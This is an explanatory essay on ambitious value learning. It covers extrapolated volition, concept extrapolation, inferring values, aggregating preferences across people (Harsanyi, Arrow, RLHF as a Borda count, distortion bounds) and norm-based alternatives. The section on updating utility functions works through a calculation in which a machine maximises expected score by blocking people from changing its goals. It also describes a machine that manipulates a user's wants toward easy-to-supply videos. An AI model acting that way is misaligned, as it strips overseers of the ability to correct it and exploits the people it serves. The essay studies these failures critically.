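A machine might avoid the limits of present behaviour by predicting what someone would want after much more thought. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known version of this idea. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarises it, an AI would predict what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we hope to be. The AI would do this for humanity as a whole and look for wishes that converge, but the idea can also apply to one person.

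This is a good answer to the argument about odds. If the machine could simulate the woman living among copied minds and thinking about them for years, her conclusions would be new evidence, and they might well differ under U₁ and U₂. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah said that extrapolated volition, in this sense, was "not bad" as a definition of what we might want. But he didn't think we could build it, because the machine would have to predict both future environments and how people would adapt to them.

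We would also have to choose which imagined version of her should decide. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what an idealised version of her would value. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light, for reasons he can't understand, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or it may have become so alien that its wishes have nothing to do with him.

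If Carlsmith had a utility function written down somewhere in his head, he could check whether the galaxy-sized version still had the same one. But then he wouldn't need to consult it at all, because he could read the function directly. He assumes that people have no such thing, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, and that the idealisation is supposed to turn this into a set of values. Someone therefore has to choose how to idealise, and he finds problems with each way of choosing:

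- **By the facts alone.** Full information would stop someone from drinking petrol that she thought was gin. It wouldn't tell her how to balance a simple principle against a strong intuition.
- **By what she now thinks is a good way to reflect.** She may be torn about this too, or may favour a method that she would reject if she knew where it led.
- **By what her idealised self would approve of.** This is circular, and too easy to satisfy. Someone who brainwashed her into maximising paperclips could also leave her convinced that the process had enlightened her.

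The order in which she learns things may also matter. One simulation of the woman might first meet copies who have no rights, and another might first see a man win an election by copying himself. Even if both eventually learn everything, they could reach different views about votes. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah agreed that a person's life goals could depend on which convincing moral arguments they hear. Another participant hoped his own conclusions would still cluster around what he now considers most important.

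Carlsmith thinks something like this could be true. Few of his possible idealised selves, for instance, would want to maximise helium. His arguments show only that extrapolations might diverge. They may agree on broad matters, such as avoiding extinction, and disagree on details, such as who votes. That much agreement would be enough for many purposes, but a machine that maximised one extrapolation would impose that extrapolation's answers on the details too. Carlsmith concludes that people can't always defer to the selves they might become, and that they have to create themselves, often in the present.

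### Extending a concept to new cases

Armstrong explains a different approach to Filan in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Concepts often break down when we learn something new, and he wants machines to extend them sensibly, as physicists did with energy when they adopted relativity. Sometimes an old concept has more than one successor. For example, the everyday idea of temperature led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels.

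Armstrong's company has tested this on pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". A program could learn to recognise either the smile or the word, and the training pictures would not show which it had learned. When it is later given smiling faces with "sad" written on them, it should detect that the expression and the word no longer match and propose both as possible meanings of its goal.

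"One mind" and "one person" diverge in this way once copying becomes possible. A machine that identified this difference and proposed both rules would be much safer than one that had adopted U₁ without considering U₂. Armstrong thinks including the right extension among the candidates may be harder than choosing between them.

His favourite moral example is the American declaration that "all men are created equal". Its writers did not mean to give women the vote, but he thinks the suffragettes' cause followed fairly directly from those words. The example shows that people can extend a value successfully, but it is weaker evidence that a machine could do it for them, because people needed well over a century of argument to get there. We also judge the result by values that this process helped to form.

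Filan raised the opposite worry, that there are too many ways to extend any concept. He wants a high bank balance, but perhaps he wants it only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and after that he wants a low one. All his behaviour so far fits both this goal and the goal of always having a high balance. Armstrong replied that a machine should ignore sudden reversals unless there is some hint of them, as scientists do when they generalise from data. Human values don't usually reverse like that, and people would say they don't want theirs to.

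This is a good reply, and it limits what we can conclude from the argument about odds. When two functions fit the evidence equally well, the observer has to rely on his initial beliefs, but sometimes those are obviously right. The copied voters are a harder case because both rules are natural ways to extend what people do now.

For such cases, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture, for example adding up the logarithms of the candidates' scores. The table applies this to three ways of organising elections, using invented scores and base-10 logarithms.

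| Arrangement | Score under U₁ | Score under U₂ | Sum of scores | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy votes | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Copies share one vote | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Two chambers, one elected by each rule, must agree | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.4 |

Adding the scores slightly favours the two extremes, but adding their logarithms clearly favours the compromise, because a very low score under either function then counts heavily against an arrangement. Armstrong describes this kind of mixture as a placeholder. It works badly when the candidate functions assign high value to opposite things, such as when one of them assigns high value to extreme suffering.

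He also mentions a simpler way to protect a principle, by not creating the cases that would undermine it. Here that would mean banning copies. Like the two chambers, this might be a sensible policy, but both are political decisions that people might reasonably want to make for themselves.

Armstrong doesn't think there is a true essence of human values for machines to find. He takes this to mean that no theory guarantees that extrapolation will work or that it will fail. He regards the question as mostly experimental.

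### Inferring values from other values

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that our values are more predictable than many AI safety researchers assume. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He inferred this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health, rather than from watching how the cousin behaves around scorpions.

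De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value V of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much a person values the outcome o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much better she expects things to go with regard to x, by her own values, if o happens than if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is −10 without the vaccination and −4 with it, so the vaccination is worth 6 to her even if she doesn't value it for its own sake.

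If a woman goes to a clinic for a flu vaccination, standard IRL might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and learn nothing about her attitude to flu. De Font-Reaulx wants machines to learn why people value things, so that they can predict what people would want in new situations. He points out that we can be sure people would want to avoid catastrophes that have never happened, because these would destroy so much of what they already care about.

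The best reason to reject a sweeping version of Shah's claim is that present goals tell us a good deal about what people want for the far future. For example, people would rather not be wiped out, and a machine that couldn't infer this would be bad at learning what people want.

It helps less with the copied voters. Suppose the woman values equal votes because they stop anyone from dominating everyone else and because they give a say to everyone whose interests are at stake. Today both reasons support the same rule. Once people can copy themselves, giving every copy a vote would include more minds but also make domination easier. In the formula, one impact is positive and the other negative, so the total depends on how much weight she gives to each, which she has never had to decide when voting in ordinary elections.

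Her views on other present-day questions might provide some evidence. If she thinks parents should be able to cast extra votes for their children, she may care more about inclusion than about preventing domination. So a richer model of why she values things could change the odds between U₁ and U₂, which ordinary voting couldn't. It would settle which one is right only if her reasons already had fixed weights and those weights stayed the same in a world full of copies. De Font-Reaulx notes that a machine can match all the values someone has communicated and still be wrong about the rest. He also leaves open what the machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone enjoys smoking because he thinks it is harmless.

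### Updating as people change

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry asked why the machine couldn't just keep updating its utility function as people changed. Shah called the idea broadly reasonable but saw two problems with it.

A machine may have reason to prevent people from updating its utility function. Suppose it now maximises U₁ and expects to score 10 U₁ points a year. There is a 30% chance that after one year people will switch it permanently to U₂, under which its work would score no U₁ points. Over ten years, leaving people free to make the switch yields 10 + 9 × 7 = 73 U₁ points on average, whereas blocking it yields 100. Blocking is therefore the better plan under U₁, even if the machine neither dislikes people nor values its own survival.

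Shah suggested that the machine might keep each utility function only for a limited time. If the current function counts only the coming year, the machine scores 10 whether or not the update happens later, so it has no reason to interfere with it.

The second problem remains, which is that a machine can do something irreversible before the update arrives. If giving every copy a permanent vote is the quickest way to score well this year, the machine will do it. By the time people decide they prefer U₂, the copies may be in the majority and could vote to keep their votes.

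A machine that tries to satisfy whatever people want at the time faces a further problem, because it can influence what they want. Suppose a man wants to learn the piano. His machine can help him practise, or show him entertaining videos until videos are all he wants. In these invented figures, the first column uses the wants he starts with and the second uses the wants he ends up with.

| What the machine does | Score by his wants at the start | Score by his wants at the end |
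|---|---|---|
| Helps him to practise | 6 | 6 |
| Shows him videos | 1 | 9 |

A machine that maximises the second column will choose the videos, since videos are much easier to supply than musical skill. Maximising the first column avoids this, but rules out good changes in what he wants. If he becomes a father and would rather spend his evenings with his daughter, the machine will keep sending him back to the piano.

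When Perry asked about value drift, Shah said that he wants his values to change as he learns more, and that he expects he will eventually stop endorsing his present ideas about the future. But his values could also change in ways he wouldn't endorse. A machine would have to tell these two kinds of change apart, and asking the person afterwards may not help, because the man with the videos may be delighted with his new life.

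Carlsmith considers a possible test for manipulation, which is whether the same method could have convinced someone of anything. But people become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few of us regard that as brainwashing. A message may also work only because of its content and still seem manipulative. He gives the example of people who try a machine that produces bliss and come to see time in it as the highest good, perhaps because they have discovered something and perhaps because they are addicted.

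### Keeping several utility functions in play

Since no one knows which utility function is right, a machine could consider many and give each a probability. Shah explains in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* why this doesn't solve the problem. To choose between plans, the machine takes the average of the functions, weighted by their probabilities:

U(outcome) = P(U₁) × U₁(outcome) + P(U₂) × U₂(outcome)

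Once all the evidence is in, the probabilities stop changing and this average is a single utility function. For the observer who was 70% sure of U₁, the three voting arrangements in the earlier table score 7.03, 3.07 and 5. His machine would give every copy a vote and would gain nothing by asking anyone about it again.

Uncertainty is more useful before all the evidence is in. Suppose the machine expects people to settle the question eventually and believes their answer will reveal which function is correct. Waiting and then choosing the right arrangement would be worth 10 points, or 9 if the delay subtracts 1. Either is better than 7.03, so the machine has a reason to wait and ask. Shah does say that uncertainty can help for other reasons, and that most researchers don't see it as a solution to this problem.

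The benefit depends on the machine treating people's later answers as evidence. If it assumes that their present behaviour has already revealed all their values, it will treat a later answer as a mistake. It will also ignore further changes of mind if it takes the first considered answer as final. A commenter on the same post asked whether a machine could understand that the values it learns are only "interim" ones, which people hold while they work out what they really want. Shah thought that uncertainty combined with an allowance for systematic mistakes might be enough, but that the problem seemed hard and nobody had yet tackled it.

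Someone could also build the listening into the utility function by ranking highest the futures in which the machine does whatever people later decide, but the machine could then score well by influencing what they decide, as with the videos. Such a ranking is still formally one utility function, since Shah allows these functions to depend on the whole course of events.

The post also mentions ways to make a slightly wrong function less dangerous by maximising it less. A quantilizer, for example, ranks possible actions by how well they are likely to score and picks at random from the top few per cent. If the actions it considers are mostly ones a sensible person might take, it will rarely choose a strange plan that exploits an error in the function. This limits the damage if the function is wrong about copied voters, but it doesn't correct the error.

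### What Shah proposed instead

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah said that IRL could still help in the short term. A machine would infer what people want in their present environment, help them get it, and check with them as things changed. People would encounter new situations and form their own views about them, and the machine would infer those views only afterwards. He also wanted the machine to leave people in effective control of any power it had.

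He thought machines might learn social norms as well as individual wants. He admitted that smashing a glass in a restaurant would sometimes be fun, but people don't do it, and a machine that understood why might help develop new technology but wait to deploy it until someone had checked that it was safe.

IRL might also help infer meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how their preferences should develop or how a machine should interpret them. The woman might have no view about copied voters but a firm view that people, not a machine, should decide the matter by public debate. Present behaviour could reveal such a view, since people already argue about how to make decisions. Shah thought inferring meta-preferences was worth trying at some point but wasn't sure it would work. Carlsmith's problems arise here too, because people can be as confused about how to reflect as they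 are about what they want.

Shah was also optimistic about methods that use AI to extend human reasoning by helping a person break a hard question into smaller ones and work through far more arguments than she could alone. If copying became possible, that person would start to ask why she had cared about equal votes, and her extended reasoning would include the same question. But these methods reproduce only the reasoning that people can put into words. Shah also acknowledged that most people don't do moral philosophy, and that moral progress may depend on new generations with different views.

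He admitted that his alternative was short on concrete details. He firmly rejected inferring one utility function and optimising it forever, but thought that functions that change over time, or uncertainty about several functions, might still work. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, he accepted that a machine with a slightly wrong function might do only slightly worse than the ideal. His position is best understood as a judgement about risk. Nobody has shown that an inferred function would lead to disaster, but it could not be checked beforehand in the situations where it mattered most, and a machine that optimised it forever would leave no chance to correct it.

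Shah's later work mostly continues in the same direction. In the discussion of the later interview, he gave roughly a 10% chance that treating people as expected utility maximisers would turn out all right, which is low, but not low enough to call the question "settled". The introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*, from his sixth year as a PhD student, says that he was looking for ways to specify good behaviour other than reward functions.

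After Shah joined DeepMind, he discussed assistance on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. In this approach, a machine learns what someone wants while helping her, so it can ask questions and wait for answers before it acts. Assistance can still involve a reward function. In the comments on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah had described an early version in which the person and the robot together optimise a reward, although the robot doesn't maximise a utility function of its own. Assistance keeps the person involved, as Shah recommended in 2018, but it still needs an account of what happens when her wants change.

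## Why agreement about each person's goals does not give one goal for all

A machine that assists one person can consult her again whenever her wants change. But a machine that shaped the far future would affect everyone, and people want different futures. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry asked whether we would want to extend every person's reasoning to its end and then combine the resulting preferences. Shah answered the part about extending one person's reasoning but did not address combining preferences.

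Suppose Ann wants most of the Earth to return to wilderness, and Bob wants cities to cover it. Ann, Bob and everyone who knows them agree about what each of them wants, but that agreement doesn't settle which future to choose. If Shah is right that people understand each other because they think alike, and not because they share values, then people can understand each other's goals perfectly and still disagree completely about which to pursue.

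### Whose scores count for more

One way to choose between futures is to score each one for each person and add up the scores. For example, Ann might give X a 1 and Y a 0, while Bob gives X a 0 and Y a 1.

| Scores used | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Ann's doubled | 2 | 1 | X |
| Bob's doubled | 1 | 2 | Y |

Neither of them would act differently in any row, because behaviour fixes a person's scores only up to scale.

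Ann's and Bob's choices between gambles don't show how the strength of their feelings compares. If Ann is equally happy with a particular mixture of wilderness and cities or a coin toss between X and Y, the mixture is worth 0.5 to her, on a scale set only by her own worst future (0) and best future (1).

How consistently Ann and Bob choose doesn't show which of them cares more, either. If Bob is more consistent than Ann, he may care more about the difference or, like the man between the two cafés, he may just choose more carefully.

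A designer could rescale everyone's scores so that each person's worst future gets 0 and their best gets 1. But this gives a man who barely minds what happens as much influence as one whose worst future is torture. Adding a future that nobody would choose can also change which of the other two wins. Suppose someone adds W, a poisoned Earth. For Ann, the drop from Y to W is nine times as large as the drop from X to Y, while Bob finds W exactly as bad as X. After rescaling, Ann gives X, Y and W scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, and Bob gives them 0, 1 and 0. X and Y were tied before, but Y now beats X by 1.9 to 1, although neither person has changed their mind about X or Y.

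People do compare each other's interests, sometimes easily. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who would find wearing a mask inconvenient but would make another person severely ill by not wearing one. Most of us give the illness more weight. They argue that any such comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. Nearly everyone would give the same justification in the mask case, but they might not in the case of wilderness and cities.

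### The best argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the strongest case for adding up utilities in 1955. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out his theorem for a machine that serves many people. It has four premises:

- Each person ranks gambles by their average utility, as expected utility theory requires.
- The machine does the same with a utility function of its own.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the machine.
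- Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely things are.

The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where the weights w are the same for every outcome x. Ann and Bob show roughly why. A coin toss between X and Y is worth 0.5 to each of them, and the machine must score it halfway between its own scores for X and Y. The same goes for every other gamble, so the machine's score has to rise in a straight line with Ann's utility and with Bob's.

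Anyone who rejects weighted sums has to give up one of these premises. For instance, many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to let Ann have her way. But a machine that scores X and Y equally and ranks gambles by their average score can't rank the toss above either outcome, because the toss has the same average score as X or Y alone.

The premise about beliefs is the least realistic. Suppose a project will lead to either X, which Ann wants, or Y, which Bob wants. Ann is 90% sure that it will lead to X, and Bob is 90% sure that it will lead to Y, so both value it at 0.9 and prefer it to a compromise worth 0.6 to each. With equal weights, the machine scores the project at 1, because exactly one of them will get what they want, and the compromise at 1.2. It therefore has to choose the compromise, even though both of them prefer the project.

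Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open. Doubling Ann's scores and halving her weight changes nothing, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone decides how her scale compares with Bob's. Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining a person who must choose a future without knowing who she will be in it, and who thinks she is equally likely to be anyone. That is a good argument for impartiality, but to choose between X and Y, she still has to judge whether Ann would gain more from X than Bob would from Y, the comparison that nobody could find in their behaviour.

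### When only rankings are available

A machine could avoid comparing scales by using only the order in which each person ranks the futures. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how little this allows. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list his conditions for a rule that combines rankings:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
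- It produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
- Its order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the rule.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual response is to relax the third condition. This allows many reasonable rules, but they give different answers. In their example, 23 people rank three options:

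| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then wins by beating B 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares options two at a time. Most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule discards the narrowest majority, A's 12 to 11 over B, and B wins.

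A machine could know all 23 rankings perfectly, and any of the three options could still win, depending on the rule.

### Learning one reward from many people

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences, often without choosing a rule for combining them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers fit a single reward function to all the comparisons. They usually assume noisy rationality and treat the comparisons as if one person had made them all. They then train the model to give answers that score highly.

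Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a Borda count. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward function, the rewards rank the answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the reward function fits as well as it can, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, equals its actual average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. In the example with 23 people, C would get the highest reward because it wins 54% of its comparisons, compared with 52% for B and 43% for A.

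A Borda count can go badly wrong when a few people care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 9.2 points, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

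Combining preferences also gives people a reason to misreport them. In the same example, nine people rank B first and C second. If two of them pretend to like C least, C drops to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins with 24. The machine would then infer the wrong preferences for those two people unless it allowed for their tactics. So the way a machine combines people's goals can make each person's goals harder to infer.

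A system can at least detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward functions that give each answer a range of scores, using data from raters who had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward function trained on the same mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a model. Scoring answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13% in the best version, which judged helpfulness almost as well as the ordinary function. The disagreement in this data was between two criteria, not two groups of people, and using the low end of the range is itself a choice about whose objections matter most.

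### How much the combined reward can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far such methods can fall short. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses with the same reliability, β. They therefore assume a way to compare utilities between people, which Ann's and Bob's behaviour couldn't provide.

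Even so, if each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 when β is large. If RLHF may change the model freely, its distortion is at most the square of this expression, and for large β it is at least about β.

| β | Best guarantee possible | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
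| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

A distortion of 2.53 means that people get about 40% of the average utility they could have had. Distortion rises as people choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel. Someone with a high β picks her favourite almost every time, even when she hardly cares, whereas someone with a low β wavers in such cases.

The population behind the first column can be constructed as follows. With β at 5, suppose 20% of people assign one option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The other 80% assign that option 0 and every other option 0.1. Every option then wins about half its comparisons against each of the others. The first option has an average utility of 0.20 and the rest have 0.08, but this difference doesn't show up in the comparisons.

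RLHF can do much worse when designers limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, as they do in practice. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and that it is unbounded under some ways of pairing answers. This can happen when nearly all the comparisons involve one popular answer. The rewards fit those comparisons well but may rank two other answers in the wrong order, and the limit on training may leave the model to choose between those two.

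Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by not fitting a reward function. It looks for a mixture of answers that would win at least half the time against any other mixture the limit allows. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the limit. All these results concern worst cases, so they don't show how much users of real systems lose.

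Better data would help show how preferences vary across the population. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough to work this out, under certain conditions. But someone would still have to decide what to maximise. In the paper's example, one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Adding the utilities gives equal totals, but multiplying them favours the first answer, by 4 (2 × 2) to 3 (3 × 1) for each pair made up of one person from each half.

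They also describe a more basic failure. If a reward function can use only a limited set of features, it may rank one answer above another even when every person prefers the second. This violates the unanimity condition that both Harsanyi and Arrow relied on.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to deliberately choose a rule for combining people's judgments. A jury could rank a model's answers, and developers could combine the rankings with a published voting rule before fitting the reward function. Alternatively, developers could train a program to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine its predictions for a representative sample of everyone affected. Either way, people could see the rule and object to it, which they can't easily do when it is a by-product of fitting a reward function.

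The developers would still have to decide who votes. Conitzer and colleagues note that small children and animals may need representatives, and in decisions about the far future most of the people affected have not been born. They also ask whether the votes of experienced judges should get more weight.

Adding nearly identical options can also change which option wins. In one of their examples, 52% of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. If the two floors of the Chinese restaurant are listed separately and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with the most first choices. Near-copies also badly affect Borda count, and a machine that can describe a thousand versions of Ann's wilderness would produce many near-copies.

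Friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree might have separate AI systems. This could work well for chatbots. But Ann and Bob share one Earth, and if each had a powerful system working toward the future they want, the systems might conflict.

### Norms that both could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving up the search for a combined utility function. They want many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. Ann and Bob can disagree about how good X and Y are and still agree that neither person may use a machine to impose X or Y. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield similarly argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that shared judgements and cooperative norms hold societies together, and that AI systems should follow these as they change.

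Negotiation can also avoid the problem of scale. One well-known solution multiplies each side's gains over having no deal and picks the deal with the highest product. Doubling Ann's scores doubles every product, so the choice of deal stays the same. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing the probability p of getting X, with Y otherwise, and both score 0 if they fail to agree. The product p × (1 − p) is highest at one half, so they toss a coin. Harsanyi's conclusion does not apply to this method because it ranks the toss above both X and Y.

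The outcome now depends heavily on what each side would get without a deal. If Ann could secure 0.4 on her own, the product becomes (p − 0.4) × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. Ann gets a better deal because she would lose less if they failed to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that a fair agreement may require a fair starting position, or reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. Either requirement reintroduces a moral judgement that we can't get from observing Ann and Bob.

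People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that machines could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, that many systems affect others too little to need agreement, and that people have good reason to agree at least on minimal safety standards. They also expect norms to be easier to agree on than a single scale for ranking every outcome, which is persuasive because people with very different aims already live under shared laws. The reply about hypothetical negotiation is weaker for the far future, because predicting what Ann and Bob would agree to then is hard for the same reasons as predicting what either would want.

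Shah's norm-following AI, which he first sketched in the interview, is a more modest version of this approach. He later explained it by separating what a machine should do from what it should not do. He expected ordinary research to make progress on the first, and thought catastrophes would come from failures of the second. A machine that sees a clean carpet, for example, might infer that people don't walk on it in muddy shoes. Shah thought learning such norms should be easier than ambitious value learning, because people learn norms reliably as children but don't fully know their own values.

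But norms have gaps that a capable machine might find. One reader imagined a society that encourages people to say whatever others will find interesting. That is harmless among humans, but a machine with far greater skill might produce words that people couldn't stop listening to. Shah thought that fixed norms would very likely fail in this way, and that norms would have to change as fast as the world does. Existing norms can also be unjust, as when they denied women the vote, and a machine that strictly enforced them could make them harder to change.

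Ann and Bob might both accept a norm that no machine may bring about either future until the public has decided between them. This is close to what Shah wanted, since it leaves the choice to people. But if cities keep growing while the public debates, the delay favours Bob.
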